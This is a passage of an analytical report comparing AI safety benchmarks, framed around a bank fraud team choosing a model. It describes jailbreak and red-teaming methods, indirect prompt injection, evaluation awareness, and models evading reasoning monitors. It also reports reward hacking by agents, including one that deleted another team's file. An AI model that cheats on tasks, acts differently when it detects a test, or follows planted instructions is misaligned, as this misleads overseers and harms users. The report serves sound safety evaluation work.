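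This problem is probably much smaller for the models most teams would choose today. The sample includes several models from 2019 to 2023 and several without instruction training. Instruction training was associated with fewer unclear answers (a correlation of −0.49), while the association with parameter count was weaker and not statistically significant. On HarmBench, the rates for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B were 18% and 22%. Gemma 4 12B is three times as large as the largest model in the study, and published AIR-Bench results for models with at least 7 billion parameters show far fewer unclear answers. The fraud team should still count unclear answers, particularly if it also tests phone versions.

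Formatting failures can also distort scores. On BBQ, the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 often wrote "Okay" where the test expected A, B or C, so its accuracy was close to zero. A reader could mistake that score for extreme bias.

The choice of judge also made a large difference. Shaik and colleagues' counts imply that GPT-4o labelled 7% of the HarmBench answers harmful and Llama 3.1 405B labelled 16% harmful. Switching from GPT-4o to Llama would therefore have more than doubled the measured attack success rate on the same answers, even though the two judges gave the same label to 75% of them and disagreed on whether an answer was safe or harmful in only 4% of cases. No people labelled the answers, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate.

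### Rankings that depend on unclear answers

When many answers are unclear, the way a benchmark counts them can decide which model comes first. Suppose model A gives 40% safe answers, 10% harmful ones and 50% unclear ones, while model B gives 60%, 35% and 5%. Their average scores are:

- Model A: 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.65
- Model B: 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.625

A is slightly ahead, but other ways of counting the same answers give different results:

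| Treatment of unclear answers | Model A | Model B | Leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count as 0.5 (plain average) | 0.65 | 0.625 | A |
| Count as harmful | 0.40 | 0.60 | B |
| Count as safe | 0.90 | 0.65 | A |
| Leave out | 0.80 | 0.63 | A |
| Adjusted score | 0.325 | 0.594 | B |

Model A scores higher than model B if an unclear answer counts for more than about 0.44 points, and lower if it counts for less. Nothing about the two models justifies setting that value at 0.5.

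The rankings of real models also depended on how unclear answers were scored. Shaik and colleagues recalculated the rankings with unclear answers worth 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 point, and with those answers left out. On HarmBench, the gap between a model's best and worst rank averaged 7.44 places among 16 models. On Simple Safety Tests, where few answers were unclear, it averaged 0.75 places.

The adjusted score in the last row is their proposed remedy:

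adjusted score = average score × (1 − share of unclear answers)

The adjusted score is 0.65 × 0.50 = 0.325 for model A and 0.625 × 0.95 = 0.594 for model B. Shaik and colleagues intend it as a diagnostic of how much of a score remains after a penalty for unclear answers. It does not work as a measure of safety, because A's adjusted score would rise from 0.325 to 0.40 if all of its unclear answers became harmful.

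This also affects the real results. GPT-2 Small gave harmful answers to 1% of the HarmBench prompts and unclear answers to 86%, for an adjusted score of 0.08. H2O's Danube2 1.8B chat model gave harmful answers to 51% and still got a higher adjusted score, 0.21. GPT-2 Small is less dangerous than Danube2, but only because it is incompetent.

Publishing the shares of safe, harmful and unclear answers avoids the problem, because readers can use whichever they need. Someone estimating present danger needs the harmful share. A researcher testing a defence on a small model needs all three, because a defence that merely damaged the model would also raise its average score by turning harmful answers, which score 0, into nonsense, which scores 0.5.

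### Frontier models and obvious requests

Frontier models rarely produce nonsense. They refuse plainly worded harmful requests so reliably that their scores cluster near the top, a form of saturation common in benchmarks. They comply far more often when the wording is less familiar.

*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) takes harmful requests from AILuminate, an industry safety benchmark, and uses a language model to disguise them as humanities exercises. A request might become an allegorical tale to interpret or a theological dispute to settle, with the harmful goal unchanged. Across 31 models, fewer than one in 25 original requests succeeded, compared with more than half of the rewritten ones. Anthropic's models did best, failing on about one in six rewritten requests, while those of several other developers failed on about two-thirds or more.

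The rewritten prompts also separate models much better. With 200 prompts per model, the difference between failure rates of 2% and 4% could easily be due to chance. The difference between 17% and 42%, roughly the rates for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on the rewritten prompts, is far too large to attribute to chance.

The failure rates depend on a fairly broad definition of failure. Three open-weight models judged the answers by majority vote, including DeepSeek V3.2, which had also written the disguises. They were told to count an answer as unsafe if it engaged positively with an unsafe request by offering advice or workarounds, so some attacks counted as successful may have produced text of little use to a criminal. But a broad definition would affect the original requests as well as the disguised ones, so it is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the two.

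Harder prompts can make a benchmark a worse test of small models. A model has to work out what an allegory means before it can help or refuse, and Shaik and colleagues found more unclear answers on complex prompts. If the fraud team adopted this style, Gemma 4 12B might look safer than Claude Opus 5.5 because it failed to understand the request. The team could check for this by writing a harmless version of each prompt, such as the same kind of allegory with a bread recipe hidden in it. If a model cannot find the recipe, its failure to help with fraud is not evidence of caution.

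**Single tries and consistency.** A near-perfect score can also hide differences in how consistently models refuse. Suppose two models each refuse 98% of 200 prompts in a single run. Model X has a 2% chance of helping with any prompt on any try, while model Y always helps with the same four prompts and never with the others. If the team runs every prompt ten times, the share of prompts that a model refuses every time is:

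- Model X: 0.98¹⁰ = 82%
- Model Y: 98%

An attacker with ten tries could get help from model X on about 37 of the 200 prompts, but from model Y on only four. Model Y's developer could study those four prompts and perhaps fix the model's responses to them. A single run cannot distinguish the two models, so repeating the test on a frontier model is more useful than you would expect from its near-perfect score.

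### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how the model behaves. This could make a benchmark score too optimistic, or even make a new model look safer than its predecessor when it is not.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of the fraud team's prompts as tests and refuses all of those, but helps with 10% of the rest. Its attack success rate is 2%. If its successor recognises 95% of the prompts and otherwise behaves the same, the rate falls to 0.5%. The team would report a fourfold improvement, but both models would help real fraudsters 10% of the time if they never mistook real use for a test.

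Whether small models can help researchers study evaluation awareness depends on how it changes with model size. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, looked for it in the activations of models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They built a probe for each layer of each model from 203 contrasting examples of testing and ordinary use. They then used AUROC to measure how well the probes separated the two kinds of prompt in a new set of 400. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

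The signal became stronger with model size, and Chaudhary and colleagues described the trend as a power law that could predict awareness in larger models. The evidence for such a prediction is thin. They report 15 models, but the paper names only ten outside the Qwen family. They excluded Qwen because it did not fit the trend and they suspected that its training data had included benchmark questions. They also used the best layer of each model, and larger models usually have more layers, so they have more chances to score high by luck.

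Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used the same method on 11 models, including Qwen, and found no common trend:

| Family | AUROC of the best probe, by number of parameters |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 | 0.76 (2B), 0.66 (9B), 0.59 (27B) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.71 (0.5B), 0.79 (1.5B), 0.79 (3B), 0.69 (7B), 0.75 (14B), 0.73 (32B) |
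| Llama 3.2 | 0.87 (1B), 0.69 (3B) |

The signal weakened with size in Gemma 2 and moved up and down in Qwen 2.5. Two checks found no sign that memorised test questions explained the Qwen results, although wider exposure to writing about AI tests could still explain them. Chaudhary and colleagues had tested different models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, so the two sets of measurements may both be correct. But the formula fails on Gemma 2, only one generation earlier, so it is not a safe basis for predictions about GPT-6.2 Astra.

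The layers with the strongest signal also changed, from the last few in the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter Qwen models to the first few in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter ones. A tester who looked only at the layers that worked best in a small model could miss the signal in a large one.

Manek also asked each model directly whether the prompts came from a test or from real use, and a strong internal signal did not guarantee a correct answer. The smallest Llama model had the strongest signal, but only 60% of its answers were usable, and only 51% of those were right. Gemma 2 2B was right 77% of the time.

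*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of recognition on 37 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, using conversation transcripts. Twenty-four did better than chance. The best, Qwen3 14B, had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people. A tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of only about 0.07, while instruction training added 0.05 to 0.17 within a family. Under the size trend, a gain of 0.17 would require a model about 270 times as large.

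When Nayan and colleagues used prompts that varied format and purpose separately, the best AUROC for telling a test from real use fell to 0.62, and several models that had done well fell to about chance. Some of the models had apparently learned what a benchmark looks like and could not otherwise tell the two apart.

They also tested whether framing changes behaviour, using 200 HarmBench prompts and 35 models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. These averages suggest that either reminder makes models less likely to comply, not that models are safer in tests than in real use. Compliance fell much more in some models, by up to 44 percentage points, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular model.

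Frontier models recognise tests more often than these small ones seem to. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) summarises OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), in which OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of being tested, sometimes without writing it down. In September, OpenAI had added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider this absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

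The newer model showed more signs of awareness, but that does not prove that awareness made it behave better. This is hard for outsiders to check without access to Astra's internals. They could inspect Gemma 4 12B instead, but the studies of open-weight models give little reason to think that Gemma's awareness would predict Astra's.

Using only Astra's answers, the fraud team could still place each harmful request in a long, ordinary conversation with a bank customer and compare the results with those for the bare request. If the model helped more often in the realistic version, the bare benchmark would overstate its safety. The model might have failed to detect that it was being tested, or the long conversation might have interfered with its refusals. In either case, the higher rate is the one that matters to a bank choosing an assistant.

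### Public prompts and new ones

A model trained on public prompts may learn to refuse that style of request without becoming much safer against others.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. A guard model is a filter that labels requests as safe or unsafe before the main model answers them. Qwen3Guard-8B labelled 91.0% of 1,300 public prompts correctly, but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study.

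The two sets are not directly comparable, because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless and only 10 of the new ones were. A filter that lets almost everything through would do well on the harmless prompts and so look worse on the new set, whether or not it had seen the public prompts before. Young's figures allow a rough correction:

| Guard model | Reported accuracy, public and new | Harmful prompts only, public and new |
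| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91% and 34% | About 90% and 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51% and 25% | About 22% and 19–27% |

The ranges in the last column allow for every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts. Qwen3Guard's drop remains almost as large after the correction. LlamaGuard's 26-point drop largely or entirely disappears, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set. Qwen3Guard therefore did much worse on new attacks, but the claim that every guard model did is too strong.

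The reason Qwen3Guard did so badly is less clear. Alibaba may have trained it on some of the public prompts, or on others written in the same explicit style. The new prompts may also have been harder, since many used a plausible professional pretext, such as a supplier asking how to get access to a company's vendor database. A genuine supplier might ask the same thing, so letting the request through is not clearly a mistake. Young acknowledges that the results cannot prove that the training data included the test prompts.

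The gap between plain and rewritten requests in the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark has the same possible explanations. Galisai and colleagues argue that current safety training generalises poorly beyond familiar wording. That is plausible, but an unfamiliar disguise would make a request harder to recognise even for a model that had never seen the original. In both studies, the new prompts differed from the old ones in difficulty as well as novelty.

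The fraud team could separate novelty from difficulty by writing 400 prompts of the same kind, publishing a random half and keeping the rest secret, so that the two halves would be about equally hard. If later models refused 98% of the published prompts and only 85% of the secret ones, publication would be the likely cause of the gap. The team would have to be careful with closed models, because running the secret prompts through an API sends them to the developer. With downloaded weights, the prompts stay on the team's computers.

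A saved open-weight model, such as a copy of Gemma 4 12B downloaded in 2026, cannot have trained on prompts the team writes in 2027, whereas the model behind an API might change after the benchmark appears. But a small model released after publication could have learned the prompts just as a frontier model could, so the download date matters more than the size.

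## Side-by-side safety tests of open and closed models

In 2026, several organisations published safety scores for open-weight and closed models side by side. The closed models usually scored as safer, often by a wide margin. But these tests rarely compare equivalent systems, because the closed models usually run inside products with filters and monitors, which the downloaded models lack.

### A product on one side and a model on the other

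Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on 1 December that deliberately keeps this difference. The firm tests closed models through their makers' own interfaces. It runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers, to simulate what a motivated attacker could do with each model. This is a fair comparison for estimating present danger, since a criminal who downloads a model has no reason to install a filter. It is less useful to a bank that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filter, because the bank would need to test the two together.

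The index combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether refusals hold under common jailbreaking techniques. It covered 56 models at launch. It includes only harms that almost everyone condemns, so it leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy. Each model receives harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subjects. A model's score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals.

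The weight a combined score gives to refusing harmful requests versus answering harmless ones can decide which model ranks first. Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 85% and answers 95%. B leads by 88.3 to 86.7 if refusals count for two-thirds of the score, but A leads by 88.8 to 87.5 if they count for three-quarters. A bank that loses customers when its assistant refuses ordinary questions should therefore look at the two rates separately.

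Testers also have to decide what to do with prompts that a provider blocks before they reach the model. Suppose a filter blocks 100 of the fraud team's 200 prompts, and the model helps with 20 of the other 100.

| Treatment of the blocked prompts | Attack success rate | What the rate describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as refusals | 20 of 200 = 10% | The product |
| Leave them out | 20 of 100 = 20% | The model, on prompts that pass the filter |
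| Send them to the model without the filter | 20 to 120 of 200 = 10–60% | The model |

Outsiders can't measure the rate in the last row for a closed model. The filter probably blocks the most blatant prompts, and the model would have refused many of those anyway. If so, the true rate is closer to 10% than to 60%, and leaving out the blocked prompts may make the model look worse than it is.

Ubicloud, a cloud company, leaves out prompts blocked by a provider's filter and reports them separately, to avoid crediting a model for its provider's filtering. On established benchmarks such as HarmBench, it found that open models matched its frontier baseline. This conflicts with most of the other comparisons, and the treatment of blocked prompts and benchmark saturation may each be part of the reason.

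A tester could measure the effect of system safeguards directly by running the same open-weight model through its developer's hosted service and on a local machine. If both versions used the same weights and settings, any clear difference would come from the safeguards. This would measure what filters contribute better than any comparison between two developers' models.

### A cyber test that refusals cut short

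The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, by the safety non-profit SaferAI. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, but it refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

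This is a large difference in behaviour, but it does not show that GLM-5.2 would help with every criminal request. Tests of cyber skill often present the work as a hacking challenge, which security staff also do for practice. OpenAI's gpt-oss never refused such challenges either. A tester would have to include requests with a stated criminal purpose to learn how GLM-5.2 responds to obvious malice.

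The missing score for Opus 4.7 is also ambiguous because refusals can hide a model's ability. The released gpt-oss, for example, scored zero on long biology answers because it refused them. If SaferAI had counted each refusal as a failed task, Opus would have looked incapable of hacking. Outsiders can measure both refusals and dangerous skills in GLM-5.2, but they can measure a closed model's refusals more easily than its dangerous skills unless they have a version that does not refuse.

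Z.ai can filter its own hosted service, but those filters do not apply to copies that other people run. As the experiments on altered weights showed, those people can also train away a model's refusals.

### The price of a working attack

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) measures robustness by estimating how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into components and built a toolkit that recombined them automatically. It then sent several hundred thousand prompts to four closed frontier models under identical conditions.

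Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for either would probably cost more than $14,000. Jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to find. An attack that worked on Grok in every field tested cost $58 to find, and one for cybersecurity alone cost $24.

A simple model shows why $58 is a different kind of figure from $14,000. If each candidate attack costs *c* to try and a share *u* of the candidates are universal jailbreaks, the expected cost of finding one is:

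expected cost = *c* / *u*

In a hypothetical test where each candidate costs $10 and one in six works, an attacker can expect to spend $60. If 4,200 candidates all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that *u*, the success rate, is below about 3/4,200, so the expected cost is above $14,000. Trying twice as many candidates without success would double that lower limit, though the model would be no safer. The limit therefore depends partly on how many candidates the tester tried, and the true gap between the best and worst systems could be much larger than the published one.

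The costs are also based on an attacker who puts in little effort. FAR.AI found that for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. In the simple cost model, that would reduce the cost to about a tenth.

All four models are closed, so openness cannot explain the difference between them. FAR.AI says the best systems are strong because of more than a year of steady investment in several layers of defence. A fraud team that tested only one closed frontier model could have concluded that frontier safeguards hold or that they can be broken for the price of a restaurant meal, depending on the model it chose.

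FAR.AI argues that an attacker who fails on one model will try others, so overall security depends heavily on the least secure frontier model available to them. This is also a reason to include open-weight models in the table. If GLM-5.2 helps without a jailbreak, the difficulty of jailbreaking Claude Fable 5 is a poor measure of what determined criminals can obtain, except for tasks that only Fable 5 can do.

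Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public contests in which people try to break anonymous models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single attempt succeeds, and it includes open-weight models. Of the 24 models in the contest of 16–27 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from Nvidia's open-weight family, was the easiest, with 11.4%.

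On Gray Swan's benchmark of chemical weapons requests, GPT-6.2 Astra failed in 1.4% of attempts and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 5.7%. If attempts were independent, an attacker making 50 would have a 51% chance of at least one success against Astra and a 95% chance against Neon. These rates don't contradict FAR.AI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol withstood attack, because a single success is much less than a universal jailbreak.

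### Agents that cheat and agents that follow planted instructions

Gray Swan has published reports on 78 models across 17 benchmarks. It keeps the test items private and tests new models as they are released. Two of its benchmarks test agents, and the comparison between open and closed models differs between the two.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) measures reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the task. It describes an agent that was asked to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file another team was still using. The benchmark covers 20 models and has 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant.

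| Models | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

System safeguards probably explain little of this, because most filters screen for dangerous content, and a command to delete a file has no such content. The test therefore compares the models themselves more directly than a refusal test would. The open-weight models cheated far more than the best closed models but less than the worst. Faisal gives only a range for the four open-weight models, without names or sizes, so we can't tell whether small models did worse than large ones.

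Differences between generations of one company's models were as large as many differences between companies. Google's figure fell from 62.8% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to at most 19.5% with Gemini 4, and Anthropic's fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5. The margins of error are wide because there were only 25 scenarios. The range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank is uncertain, but chance cannot explain the gap between Astra and Grok.

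The other benchmark tests indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Google's newest models were among the strongest on this test. Faisal reports that attacks on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded "in 94.3% of 15 attempts". No number of successes out of 15 gives that percentage, so the figure presumably means a 94.3% chance of at least one success within 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 17% chance of success. A result from one open-weight model is not enough to show how open-weight models perform as a group.

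A bank that wants an agent to read customers' emails should care more about prompt injection than about reward hacking. The closed models rank differently on the two, so a single safety ranking would not serve the bank well.

### Arena's ranking of open-weight models

Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' votes, published its first safety ranking for agents on 3 December. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. From 180,000 real conversations with AI systems, Arena selected 735 requests that a model should refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It gave each request five times to each of 15 open-weight models in a sandbox without internet access, and other models judged whether the agent had helped.

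The models complied in about 15% of runs on average. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate at 3.6%, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4%. MiniMax M3.1 Flash had the highest, at 44.2%. With 735 requests, the difference between the two lowest rates is about four standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. The very large Kimi model did worse than one its developer calls small, which fits the earlier evidence that training can matter more than size.

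Across five tries, the average share of requests that a model helped with at least once was 28.8%, almost double the rate for one run. For MiniMax M3.1 Flash it was 68.3%. These increases are smaller than independent tries would produce. If every request had a 44.2% chance on every run, MiniMax would have helped at least once with 95% of them:

1 − (1 − 0.442)⁵ = 0.946

The figures imply that a request that worked at least once on MiniMax worked in a little over three of the five runs on average, so the model's weaknesses are concentrated in particular requests. Arena only repeated each request in the same words, so an attacker who rephrased each failed request might do better than 68.3%.

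Models went on to comply in 26.9% of runs when their first response was to use a tool, and in 2.1% when they wrote something first. A model that is going to refuse usually starts by saying so, so this difference does not prove that making agents write first would make them safer. A researcher could test that by changing the instructions on the same model. 凤凰网 also reports that in 29.5% of cases the model refused in the end but had already acted once. A benchmark that judged only the final message would have counted these cases as safe.

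Compliance was higher for fraud (18.9%) than for cyberattacks (11.6%). If most of the 15 models share this weakness, it is the kind of finding Reiter values more than a ranking.

Leaving out closed models keeps providers' filters out of the comparison, but readers then cannot tell whether Inkling 2 Small's 3.6%, the best open-weight result, is good. It would look poor if Claude Opus 5.5 complied in 0.2% of runs, and very good if Claude complied in 10%. Readers also cannot tell whether the weakness on fraud is specific to open-weight models or common to all current ones. Arena plans to test closed models by the same method. It will then have to report separately the requests that a provider's filter stops, because otherwise the new scores would include the filters' effects and would not be comparable with the existing scores for models alone.

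### Access, size and release date

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, testing 72 models as the controller of a simulated robot in a hospital room. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as to push a patient out of bed or ignore an emergency alarm, and could refuse or choose from 11 robot actions. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

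The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 closed models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones. The models differed in much more than access:

| Family | Access | Mean violation rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | Closed | 13.5% |
| Gemini | Closed | 28.0% |
| GPT | Closed | 36.9% |
| Qwen | Open-weight | 63.4% |
| Gemma | Open-weight | 64.4% |
| Llama | Open-weight | 80.7% |

Newer models violated the principles less often in both the open-weight and closed groups. Closed models did better than open-weight ones across the whole range of release dates, so recency alone does not explain the gap. An important exception was the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo from January 2024, whose 93.3% violation rate shows that keeping the weights closed does not by itself make a model safe.

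To separate size from date, Nakao and Takemoto fitted a regression to 45 open-weight models. It described each model's violation rate as a sum of separate effects:

violation rate = baseline + size effect + date effect + family effect

The regression used a logarithmic scale for model size, so each tenfold increase counts equally. A model one standard deviation larger than average had a violation rate 10.5 percentage points lower, and a model one standard deviation newer had a rate 13.0 points lower. After adjusting for size and age, differences between model families almost disappeared. This appears to conflict with studies that found a strong effect of the developer, but the regression included only four families, and Nakao and Takemoto call the result suggestive.

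The regression excluded the closed models because their companies do not publish their sizes, so the study does not isolate the effect of access. If the closed models were, on average, one standard deviation larger and one standard deviation newer than the open-weight ones, and the same effects applied to them, these differences would account for 23.5 points of the 49-point gap. This estimate is speculative, but size and date could explain a large part of the gap.

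Publishing a model's weights does not change its answers, so openness cannot directly cause the rest of the gap between open and closed models. Open models may differ in other ways that do, such as having less safety training or lacking a provider's filters. In the closest available comparison within one developer, Google's open-weight Gemma models had more than twice the violation rate of its closed Gemini models, but the Gemma group included a model with only one billion parameters.

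The absolute rates also call for some caution. One instruction told the robot to increase a patient's oxygen supply immediately, and obeying it counted as violating the principles, though some people might consider the request reasonable. Nakao and Takemoto also turned off extended reasoning for almost all models, including those that people normally use with it. They did check for indiscriminate refusal with 270 harmless versions of the instructions. Models refused 11.9% of these on average, and there was no significant correlation between refusing harmless instructions and obeying harmful ones.

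This problem is worse in smaller comparisons. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) chose seven open-weight and six closed models, partly to study how size relates to risk. The open-weight models ranged from 27 billion to a trillion parameters, but each came from a different developer. If the larger ones behaved worse, there would be no way to tell whether the cause was their size or their developer.

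Developers also seem to differ in how much safety testing they do. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, looked for published safety results for 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, several of which make widely used open-weight models. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis found results for 31 models, and only nine of those had results at or before launch. The companies may have tested more models privately. But if they did less safety testing than Anthropic or OpenAI, some of the difference between "open" and "closed" models would be due to differences between the companies.

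A benchmark team can reduce this confusion through its choice of models. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* generally includes a large, cutting-edge system and a smaller "value" system, preferably open-weight and with fewer than 15 billion parameters, so readers get a result for both kinds of target. Adding a third model that matched one of them in size and the other in access, such as a small closed model or a large open-weight one, would make the benchmark more informative.

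### Customers, partners and the choice of tests

Several of these testers have commercial ties to companies whose models they rate. Faisal reports that Gray Swan funds its public evaluations itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. Artificial Analysis worked with Nvidia and Microsoft to develop the list of risks behind its index, with support from other companies, including Gray Swan.

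There is no sign that these ties led to good scores. Gray Swan itself reported that Nvidia's Nemotron was the easiest model to break in its November contest. Influence on the choice of tests would be harder to detect. Artificial Analysis says that its industry partners identified the harms it started with, and a company's models can score well on an index that omits the harms they handle badly. Outsiders also cannot check private test items for unfair or badly judged questions. Agreement between testers with different funding is therefore better evidence than a more precise score from any one of them.

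### Testing every release

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* objects that capability leaderboards include a new model within hours of its release, while developers measure safety privately and by their own standards. The new trackers partly address this. By early December, Gray Swan had results for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, both released in mid-November. Liu and colleagues finished their evaluations on 31 January 2026 and published two weeks later. In Gabashvili's survey, by contrast, the median study tested a model that was almost 16 months old.

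Continuous testing removes most of the publication delay, which is the strongest practical objection to frontier models as a target, but few university teams could sustain it for long. SemiAnalysis's count implies about 150 releases a year from nine Chinese companies alone. A simple refusal test on each would use few tokens, but if an agent test took a week of staff time per model, as METR's does at best, testing those releases would require about three full-time engineers. Even Gray Swan does not run every benchmark on every model. Its chemical weapons benchmark covers 54 models and its reward hacking benchmark only 20.

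Adding new models to an old benchmark also does not make it useful again. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page lists results for 81 models on 400 harmful requests and marks the benchmark as saturated. This version sends each request plainly, whereas the original HarmBench wraps requests in 16 kinds of attack. Another model would probably score near the top as well, and readers would learn almost nothing about how it handles attacks.

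Contests can help keep the attacks current. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prizes for new ways to jailbreak leading companies' models, and Gray Swan uses attacks from its contests in its tests. But scores from different months are hard to compare when the attacks change, so even a tracker meant for frontier products should keep a few old open-weight models and retest them with each new set of attacks.

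## Records of which models people use and misuse

A common argument for testing frontier models is that people rely on them, but usage records support this only by some measures. Closed assistants have hundreds of millions of users, and closed models account for most spending on the platforms that publish spending figures. But open-weight models now process most of the text on two of those platforms, and the most downloaded chat models are small. It is much harder to say which models cause the most harm, because misuse of a downloaded copy rarely leaves a record that anyone else can read.

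### What people download

Most people who download open-weight models get them from Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) analyses the site's weekly records from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models. Repeat downloads of a model by the same user on the same day count once. The paper excludes models with fewer than 200 total downloads, but the rest account for 97.6% of all downloads.

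The average downloaded model had 827 million parameters in 2023 and 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median grew only from 326 million to 406 million. A small share of downloads going to very large models is enough to explain the difference. If 97 of every 100 downloads were of models with 0.4 billion parameters and the other three were of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, the average would be 20.5 billion.

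Even the median is a poor guide to which language models to test, because most of these models do not write text. Text generators made up about 20% of downloads of the most popular models in 2025. Many of the others generate images or turn text into numbers for search and classification, and the latter are often tiny.

Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* covers only language models. In December 2025, five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had more downloads than all the tracked models from OpenAI, Mistral AI, Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and MiniMax combined. Among large models, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 had far more downloads than Qwen's.

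Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40–60% of downloads before late 2022 but only a marginal share by 2025. Unaffiliated individuals and online communities took much of that share, and Chinese companies followed. Among models released in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads and American developers for 15.8%.

Groups that repackage other developers' models accounted for over 22% of those recent downloads. They often compress models, which could change how reliably the models refuse. The fraud team could check this by running its 200 prompts on both the developer's original weights and the most popular compressed copy.

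A download shows only that a person or program fetched a file. A hosting company can download a model once and serve it to a million people. A developer who starts a new cloud machine every morning may download the same model hundreds of times without giving it to a customer. Some downloads involve no real use, such as when vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically fetches an old Meta model for its own software tests.

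To reduce this noise, the main analysis in *Economies of Open Intelligence* counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. This is sensible for measuring current popularity, but it removes most of the evidence about old models that people still use.

### Traffic and spending on gateways

A gateway lets developers send requests to many companies' models through one service. Three gateway operators publish figures on how traffic divides between open-weight and closed models:

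- OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens from December 2025 to November 2026.
- Vercel, which hosts web applications, publishes a monthly index. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports its August figures.
- Databricks, which sells data software to businesses, bases its index on more than 10,000 organisations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, gives the open-weight share.

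| Gateway | Period in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenRouter | Week of 23 November | 78% | Just over a quarter |
| Vercel | August | 56% | 14% |
| Databricks | November | 30.9% | – |

All three shares have risen quickly. OpenRouter's was 31% a year earlier, Vercel's was 13% in April and Databricks' was 7.3% in July. By October, Vercel's had passed 70%, according to heise online (2026).

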